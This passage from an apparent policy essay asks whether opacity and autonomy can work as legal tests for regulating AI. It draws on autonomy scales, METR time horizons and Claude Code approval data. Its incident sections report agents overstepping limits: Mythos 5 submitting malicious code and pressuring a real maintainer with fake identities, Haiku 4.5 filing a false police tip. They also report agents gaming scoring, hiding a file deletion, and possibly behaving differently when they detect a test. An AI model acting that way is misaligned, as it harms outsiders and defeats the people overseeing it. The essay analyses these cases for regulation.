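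Openness still matters because other tests depend on it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes tools that let outsiders trace circuits in popular models with published weights. To do the same for closed models, including Anthropic's own, outsiders need the developer's permission or a legal right of access.

### Rudin's alternative

In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, developers should build models that people can read from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original.

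Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, readable models are often no less accurate than opaque ones on data with meaningful categories, such as criminal records or credit histories. COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, can take in more than 130 facts. Rudin and colleagues found a list of three rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin's explanation is that many different models usually fit such data almost equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple.

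This suggests a different legal test. Rudin proposes that no one should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require firms to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A regulator would then compare two accuracy figures, which is far easier than measuring understanding. The difference in accuracy can be tiny, as with the two credit scorecards described earlier.

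A firm could cheat by building a weak interpretable alternative and reporting that it performed worse. Letting outsiders submit competing models would help, if they could get the data. Someone would also have to decide when a model stops being interpretable, since a person can follow three rules but not three thousand.

The main reply to Rudin is that nobody has built an interpretable model that matches the best chatbots. No list of rules can summarise a lease or write a program. A black box would pass Rudin's test for those tasks because there is no interpretable model to compare it with. A law based on that test alone would therefore constrain credit scoring but not frontier models.

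The reply depends on the task, so it doesn't cover every use of a language model. An employer might use one to score job applicants on experience and qualifications, which a points table could also do. Rudin's argument holds in full there, however impressive the model is at other things.

### Reversing the burden of proof

No test can settle most cases, so the burden of proof matters. A law could presume a system is opaque until its developer shows otherwise. The FDA already does something like this when it doubts a developer's claim that clinicians can review a program's advice.

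The presumption has practical advantages. The developer has the weights, the training data and the staff who built the system, so it can gather evidence much more easily than an official can. A firm that submits nothing stays covered, so withholding evidence no longer helps it. The regulator can also start work before researchers agree on the best measure of opacity.

Even if developers bear the burden of proof, the regulator still has to say what would count as proof. Otherwise, developers will submit whichever measure makes their systems look best, such as a coverage score for favorable prompts that they chose themselves. A sensible regulator would accept only predictions of how a system will behave in cases the regulator has selected.

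Taken literally, the presumption would also cover every pocket calculator until someone filed the required evidence, so the law would need automatic exemptions for systems such as printed scorecards, short lists of rules and programs that can do no serious harm. It would then cover nearly all large neural networks with serious consequences, because hardly any of their developers could prove much about how they work today. That is close to a definition based on technique, except that a developer could avoid regulation by understanding its product instead of having to switch to another technique.

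In principle, the law's scope would then shrink as interpretability improved, which would give firms a reason to pay for the research. Whether it shrank in the right places would depend on what evidence the regulator accepted. Measures of a model's parts have improved faster than anyone's ability to predict the behavior of whole models. If a regulator had accepted legible neurons as proof that a model was not opaque, the law's coverage could have collapsed between 2023 and 2026, as the estimated share of legible neurons rose from 1.7% to 90%. Yet in AuditBench, the internal tools of early 2026 gave an investigator little practical help. If the regulator required accurate predictions instead, the scope would shrink slowly, starting with narrow systems that seldom change.

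For the most advanced models it might not shrink at all, because the models change as fast as the tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to more immediate safety work, such as investigating particular incidents. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

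A developer might therefore prove that it understands one model, partly by reading the model's reasoning, but be unable to prove that it understands the next. Legislators may be content with that, since it would keep the newest systems covered for longest. But an exemption could then apply only to the version that the assessors tested. A company that updates its model every month would need a test that takes much less than a month, and no such test exists for anything more complicated than approving or refusing a loan.

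## Can autonomy be measured well enough for a legal test?

Autonomy should be easier to measure than opacity, because a firm decides how much freedom to give its software and usually records that decision in a settings file or a bank mandate. But many published measures of autonomy actually measure something else.

Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent to rebook cancelled flights. Three questions about the agent have separate answers:

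| Question | What it concerns | Evidence | What can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How difficult a rebooking can it complete? | Capability | Its success rate on test cases | A better model |
| What may it do, and with which tools? | Permissions | Its airline accounts and a limit of €500 per ticket | New settings |
| How often do staff step in? | Intervention | Logs of the bookings that staff stopped or corrected | Workload and habit |

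Autonomy depends on permissions and intervention, whatever the agent's capability.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known scale today comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) and describes driving:

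| SAE level | What the system does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Helps with one function, such as steering | Does the rest |
| 2 | Combines several functions | Stays engaged throughout |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Stays ready to take over |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions | Need not intervene under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

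These levels suit regulation because driving is a single task and the levels specify who has to act when something goes wrong. But they describe the car's design, so a Level 2 car is still Level 2 when its driver falls asleep.

Office agents have no single task, so Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate the levels with one agent that has to report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent's model, tools and computer stay the same at every level.

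| Level | User's role | What the user does | How the user can control the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks for help with parts of it | Directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off important actions | Can approve or refuse |
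| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log | Has only an emergency off-switch |

The level names can mislead drafters. *Defining AI Agents* also describes a scale whose levels are named after the AI's role, with "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role, so they put "collaborator" at level 2 and "consultant" at level 3. A statute covering "consultant-level agents and above" would therefore start at level 2 on the first scale and level 3 on the second.

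Adjacent levels also differ only slightly. In the example, the Level 3 agent asks what kind of report the user wants, while the Level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. A developer could move an agent between these levels by rewording a question.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates". Each would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. To find the level, a tester would first run the agent without help. If it completed enough tasks, it would be at Level 5. Otherwise the tester would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeded.

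This test works for an agent built to wait for permission, because the agent gets stuck when nobody answers. But the test also reintroduces capability, because an agent that fails through incompetence needs help to succeed too. That agent gets a low autonomy level even if its owner leaves it running unsupervised. A certifier would do better to check which actions the agent cannot take until a person responds.

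### Four dimensions instead of one

A single scale also leaves out what an agent can affect. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- autonomy, which is how far the agent acts without outside direction
- efficacy, which combines how much it can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter
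- goal complexity, which rises when the agent has to break a goal into parts and balance them
- generality, which is the range of tasks it can handle.

They score efficacy by an agent's level of impact and the setting it acts in. An agent with limited impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if people have to carry out its suggestions, and 3 if it acts directly on the physical world. An agent with comprehensive control of its surroundings scores 3, 4 and 5 in the same settings.

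The paper profiles four systems, including a language model with tools and a self-driving car:

| Dimension | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3: carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision | 4: drives without human control but may ask for remote help |
| Efficacy | 3: works mainly through people, but can also operate a computer | 4: moves through real traffic |
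| Goal complexity | 4: coordinates several objectives | 4: balances safety, speed and comfort |
| Generality | 3: works in several fields | 2: handles driving and navigation |

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its efficacy score is only 1 because it can affect nothing except the game. A regulator that looked only at autonomy would treat the two systems alike. Adding efficacy to the test would separate them, and it covers much of what a stakes condition would.

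The scores are harder to defend in court because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned them by judgement, and they say that others still need to develop consistent ways of measuring the dimensions. Their autonomy levels also describe what a system "can" do without oversight, which could mean either what it is able to do or what it is allowed to do.

### Time horizons

The most widely quoted figures on autonomous AI come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run an AI agent on the tasks and fit a curve to its results:

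P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's "time horizon". When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

By this measure, progress has been very fast. The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

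METR explains that its time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, not how long the AI can act alone. The two are often confused, but agents usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. Every model in these tests works without anyone to consult, so differences between their horizons mostly reflect capability. A model with a 12-hour horizon has no autonomy when a lawyer uses it only to comment on a draft contract.

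A legislator could still use the time horizon as a capability trigger, but would have to set the threshold carefully. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the threshold were 20 minutes, a small improvement could move a model past it.

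Long tasks cause a different problem. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had measured how long humans took on only five and estimated the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A single time horizon can't describe both that result and the models' strength in coding.

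### Reading an agent's code

Reading the program that runs an agent is a more direct way to find out what the agent may do. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for agents. Without running the applications, three researchers scored each one as low, middle or high on five attributes.

They looked for settings such as "human_input_mode", which controls when the agent consults a person and can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Another setting determines whether the agent works inside a sealed-off container or directly on the user's machine.

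| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications scored highest | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the host machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Interaction has no set end | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
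| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Overall kappa was 0.64. If raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.64 means they agreed on 82% of cases, and 0.30 means 65%.

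That is respectable for a pilot study, but the raters agreed least on what actions an agent can take, which a regulator would especially want to know. Developers can write their own tools or add a second framework, so one file rarely shows everything an agent can do.

The settings can also mislead. An AutoGen agent set to "always" consult a person may carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. In other applications, the user talks to one agent while several others work behind it without asking anyone. An inspector therefore has to check whether every agent in the system actually waits for a person to answer. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

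Code inspection is cheap and avoids the danger of running an unknown agent to see what it does. But regulators would have to demand access to the code from most commercial developers, and inspection can't show how people use the agent afterwards.

### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this later stage by analysing millions of interactions, some from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and some from other firms' software that uses its models. At the time, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action, but users could switch to automatic approval.

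New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

A regulator would conclude that experienced users give the agent more autonomy if it counted only approvals, but less if it counted only interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that these users stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble.

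That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting don't prove it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Many of these users were steering the work or saving time rather than catching a dangerous action.

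Turn length is no better a measure of autonomy, because a faster model would shorten turns without any change in supervision. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product itself also affected turn length.

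For the other firms' software, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. It had Claude rate each call from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2. About 73% of calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

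These estimates are useful for research but are poor evidence against a particular firm. Anthropic says the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging a single action. In its checks, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real, or whether someone reviewed the results later in a customer's own system.

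### A loop or a level?

All of these measures treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego reject this in *Mind the Gap*, where they call it the "levels of autonomy" fallacy. An ordinary language model takes in text and produces text. In their account, it becomes an agent when a developer places it inside a program that repeats these steps:

1. The model produces some text.
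2. The program reads the text as an instruction to use a tool.
3. The program carries out the instruction, for example by changing a database.
4. The program adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle starts again until it meets a stopping condition.

On this view, a chatbot differs from an agent in the structure of its software, and running it without human involvement does not make it an agent. An older, smaller model in a loop with access to a live database has a great deal of agency, while a very advanced model that only writes text has none. Osmond and Jego want regulators to stop discussing the machine's "reasoning" and audit the developer's decisions about tools and access.

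Their test has a practical advantage over the EU's condition of "varying levels of autonomy", which almost any software meets. An inspector can usually get a yes-or-no answer about whether a program contains such a loop.

But defining autonomy by the loop leaves out systems that a law on autonomy ought to cover. A neural network that freezes suspicious bank accounts may process each account once, with no loop and no choice of tools. It still freezes accounts without human approval, which can leave customers unable to pay their rent.

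Permissions also vary within a loop. The purchasing assistant described earlier could keep the same model and the same loop in each of these arrangements:

- It reads suppliers' catalogues and drafts orders for a manager to place.
- It places orders of up to €50 and asks about larger ones.
- It places orders of up to €5,000 without asking.
- It can also open accounts with new suppliers and run its own code.

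A test based only on the loop would treat all four alike. Osmond and Jego partly concede this, since their definition of an agentic system refers to "minimal human intervention", and the permissions they want regulators to audit can be broad or narrow. The loop is a good way to identify agents, but a regulator still needs to know what each agent is allowed to do.

Permissions don't necessarily fit on one scale of autonomy. For example, it is hard to say whether an assistant that can spend €5,000 with a single supplier is more autonomous than one that can spend €50 anywhere. A law can avoid this question by naming the permissions that matter, such as spending above a fixed sum without approval.

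### One model, many deployments

A model has no fixed level of autonomy, because the loop and the permissions lie outside it. A business can download a model that its developer released for answering questions, connect it to a customer database and let it issue refunds, all without changing the model's parameters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore see a case for regularly reassessing agents in each deployment.

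EU law can accommodate this to some extent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model and the agent are each regulated. The model's developer and the agent's provider have different duties. A third firm that only uses the agent may have duties of its own.

A law that sets duties by autonomy would have to apply to the agent as someone actually uses it. Suppose one firm develops a model, another builds a booking agent with it, and a travel agency using the agent raises its spending limit per ticket from €500 to €10,000. Only the agency knows about the change. The model's developer may not be able to tell that its model is running an agent. Anthropic, for example, says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from its customers into one session.

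This puts the burden of reporting on the firms least equipped for it. A travel agency with twelve employees may not know which settings matter. The AI agent's provider could help by supplying a plain list of current permissions and recording every change, as accounting software records who altered an invoice.

### When approval is a formality

Even an accurate record of permissions can overstate human control if users approve whatever the agent proposes, much as the lenders in the SCHUFA case nearly always followed the credit score.

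Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The approval rate alone proves little about how closely users supervised the agent, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

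The company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise the failings of human reviewers. The testers were also working in a test environment and had less to lose than programmers protecting their own files. Even so, the true rate would have to be far higher than 13.6% for manual approval to count as supervision. The reviewer in the earlier invented example caught 90% of an opaque system's 1,000 errors and left 100 to do harm, whereas one who caught 13.6% would leave 864.

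People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of them probably wanted a different approach, but they had at least read the plan. In its February study, Anthropic argues that lawmakers should not require approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from this policy, but these figures support its argument. If a rule required hundreds of approvals a day, people would probably click "approve" without reviewing the actions.

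The experiment also suggests how a regulator could test whether approval is real. The regulator could have a firm slip a few harmless but dangerous-looking requests into its employees' normal work and count how many they refuse. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If employees refused 80 of 100 such requests, the regulator could be 95% confident that their true refusal rate was between about 71% and 87%. Employees who expected a test might be more careful than usual, so the firm would have to send the requests at random times over several months.

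### What a regulator could check today

Permissions are the best candidate for a legal test. Nannini and colleagues argue that the basic compliance task for an agent's provider is a complete inventory of its external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. At the travel agency, an inspector could ask for:

- the accounts and tools that the agent can use
- the limits on each, such as the maximum price of a ticket
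- the actions that it cannot take until a person answers
- a dated record of changes to any of these.

An inspector can check much of this without relying on the firm's word. The agency's bank can confirm the spending limit, and the airline can confirm what the account allows. The limits should operate outside the model, so that a payment above €500 fails whatever the model writes. An inspector should not count an instruction to the model to spend no more than €500 as a limit, because the model might not follow it.

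Two inspectors would probably agree on such a list more often than Cihon's raters agreed on actions, because they would be reading account permissions instead of working out from code what a program might do. No study has tested this. The check should take hours for a simple agent, which a small firm could afford. A firm could improve its result only by removing permissions or adding steps that wait for a person.

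The inventory fails for an agent that has open internet access and can run any code it writes, since nobody can list everything such an agent might do. A law could put these agents in the highest category without grading them. Eight of the ten AutoGen applications could run arbitrary code, so the category would be large unless developers restricted either the code or the internet access.

Logs of how often people intervene are weaker evidence, because a low rate may mean either that the agent works well or that nobody is watching. The logs are most useful for choosing where to investigate, for instance when they show that an employee approved 400 payments in an hour. The regulator could then reserve the more expensive tests, which use planted requests, for firms that rely on human approval to stay in a lower category.

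## Do opacity and autonomy predict harm better than capability or use?

A regulator might measure opacity and autonomy accurately and still regulate the wrong systems, if the two properties have little to do with who gets hurt. Nobody has tested the link directly. To do so, researchers would have to record how well people understood a large number of systems and how freely each one acted, and then count the harm. For now there are only individual cases, with at least one for every combination of the two properties:

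| | Nobody approved each action | A person decided each action |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | A Claude model tried to get malicious code into a real software project (2026) | A criminal with little coding skill used Claude to write ransomware (2025) |
| Understood | Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money that people did not owe (2016 to 2019) | US doctors used a kidney formula that delayed transplants for Black patients (until 2022) |

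The cases help to explain how harm happens, but they are not a random sample and cannot give rates of harm.

### Agents acting without approval

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could find protected data on simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

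In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Nobody had approved the agent's steps, and staff noticed only when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct.

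*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questioning the model could have predicted the attack. On long tasks, software regularly replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary in simulations, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four pieces, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

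The model's explanations were no more reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

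This is good evidence that opacity matters, because someone with access to the model, its answers and its reasoning could still have expected it to hold back. But it does not separate the effect of autonomy from that of capability, because Mythos 5 is unusually good at hacking and a weaker model might have given up much earlier.

The same month, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Capability is a less likely explanation in this case, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. In an automated test, Anthropic had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned the murder and had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip about having seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude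 Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited purchases, logging in and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions".

Claude's false tip never reached investigators because it had been marked as spam in the site's records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw and working around restrictions on data. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

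A law that covered only the most capable models might well have missed Haiku 4.5. Coverage under a law based on permissions would have depended on whether the agent could send forms to outsiders without approval. Opacity mattered less here, since a ten-line script can also send junk forms to the police, although it would not have made up a sighting.

Both organisations responded by reducing their agents' freedom. The institute will now require staff to justify internet access, and Anthropic switched it off for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. These measures can prevent harm even though they don't make the models less capable or easier to explain.

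Monitoring may also catch many incidents without a person approving every step. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 of the cases combine overreach with deception. But no agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

### Why the incidents give no rates

The apparent frequency of these incidents depends almost entirely on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. These runs were hacking exercises with the safeguards off, so the figure has little bearing on how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use.

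Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's records for other cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The company later found a fourth, in transcripts the scan had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The wider search found only the same four incidents, or one in 120 million. Most of those transcripts came from situations where such an incident was unlikely or impossible, so the lower rate doesn't mean the models are safer.

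The four incidents were not independent either. All of them happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, where the same configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet while its instructions described a simulation without internet access.

METR's list is also selective. Eighteen of the incidents come from its own capability evaluations, and METR left out some of the cheating it found in them. Firms outside AI development rarely publish such incidents.

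To compare opaque systems with understood ones, researchers would also need to know how many of each are in use. Suppose a country has 10,000 opaque agents that cause 50 harmful incidents a year, and a million spreadsheets that cause 500. The spreadsheets cause more incidents in total, but each agent is ten times as likely to cause one. No country has such figures. Governments could start to collect them by requiring firms to register systems and report incidents.

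### Harm from systems that people understood

Robodebt did far more damage than any of the agents, using a formula simple enough for a schoolchild to check. The Australian government used it to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. The formula divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. This is correct only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight.

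Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when they received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The formula gives them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, they should apparently have received only A$50. Over 13 fortnights, the formula produces a debt of A$5,850, although they owe nothing. (The real benefit rules were more complicated.)

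Officials used to check such discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers. From 2016 the system calculated debts automatically unless the person could supply evidence, sometimes payslips from years before. In 2021 an Australian federal judge found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts.

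Better understanding would not have prevented this, because the people who ran the scheme already understood the arithmetic, and government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful. The arithmetic was much less clear to the people who received the letters, so a law that defined opacity from their point of view might have covered the scheme.

Whether Robodebt counts as autonomous depends on how strictly a law defines the term. It sent debt letters without a person approving each debt, so it was autonomous in the sense that matters to the people who received them. But people had fixed every step in advance, which makes it closer to a payroll program than to an agent. A law that excluded mere automation to keep out payroll software would also have excluded Robodebt.

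The kidney formula was neither opaque nor autonomous. Doctors use it to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, based on a blood test, age and sex. A widely used version from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In the United States, people who are not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A patient whose result was 18 before any multiplier could start at once, but a Black patient with the same result had to wait because the multiplier raised it to 20.9.

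The formula was public, and a doctor decided on each referral. The US transplant network banned the multiplier in 2022 and then ordered hospitals to correct the waiting times. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 Black patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time. A law that covers opaque or autonomous systems would probably not have covered this formula, even if it defined those terms loosely. Discrimination law and medical standards are better ways to regulate it.

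### Equal freedom, unequal conduct

Opacity and autonomy are not good predictors of harm by themselves, because similar agents with the same freedom differ in how well they behave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. An agent cheats if, for instance, it tampers with the scoring or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and did not report it.

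OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both are large neural networks that nobody can fully explain, and they faced the same scenarios, so a law based only on opacity and autonomy would treat them alike.

Capability would not have sorted the models much better. Gray Swan gives a cheating rate of 8.0% for Google's newer and more advanced Gemini 4 Neon. A capability threshold just high enough to exempt the Flash model would still cover Neon, even though Neon cheats less.

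Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar spread when they placed eight models in the same 100 simulated security exercises. The table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Share of runs | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
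| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models at 0%, GPT-5.5 is the less reassuring. It seems to have stopped mostly because it found no way to succeed, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier.

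Supporters of the proposal can reply that a scope definition only has to bring all the models under the law, not rank them. The law can then require each developer to run tests like these. That is reasonable, but regulators would then rely mostly on the tests to separate safer models from riskier ones, and a law could require the same tests of systems that it selected in some other way.

### The comparison with medicines

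If testing can separate good systems from bad ones, it is less clear why anyone needs to understand how they work. Like Tutt, the philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, compares AI with medicines that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that medicine relies on careful trials because plausible theories about mechanisms have often been wrong. Requiring AI to be explainable could therefore lead hospitals to choose a less accurate system because it comes with a more plausible explanation.

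This argument is hard to rebut for diagnostic systems. A hospital can compare a tumour-marking network's results with biopsies from patients like its own and find out how often the network is wrong, without knowing how it works internally.

The argument works less well for agents, because they choose their next action and drugs do not. A trial can miss a rare side effect, but aspirin works by the same chemistry in later patients as it did in the trial. An agent's next step depends on what it finds, and it can respond to a difficult case by contacting a stranger. Haiku 4.5 came across a murder investigation only because the test had sent it to a random page. A trial of such an agent would have to include the situations it will meet later, which nobody can list.

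A model, unlike a drug, can also recognise that it is in a trial. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercises might be a test of its conduct, whereas later Claude models did so much more often and attacked much less. The newer models may be safer, or they may only be better at spotting tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have behaved better if it had treated them as real.

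Trials can therefore make up for the opacity of a system that only gives advice, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent that acts alone in new situations.

### What a model can do for anyone who uses it

The argument about foresight and correction depends on the person supervising a system wanting to prevent harm. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal based in the UK who used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought the seller could not have written working versions alone. Having the seller approve every line would have made the system less autonomous without making anyone safer.

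Explaining the model would not have helped either, because a chemist who understood exactly how it designs nerve agents could still use it to design them. Dangers of this kind depend on how much the model adds to what a malicious person could already do.

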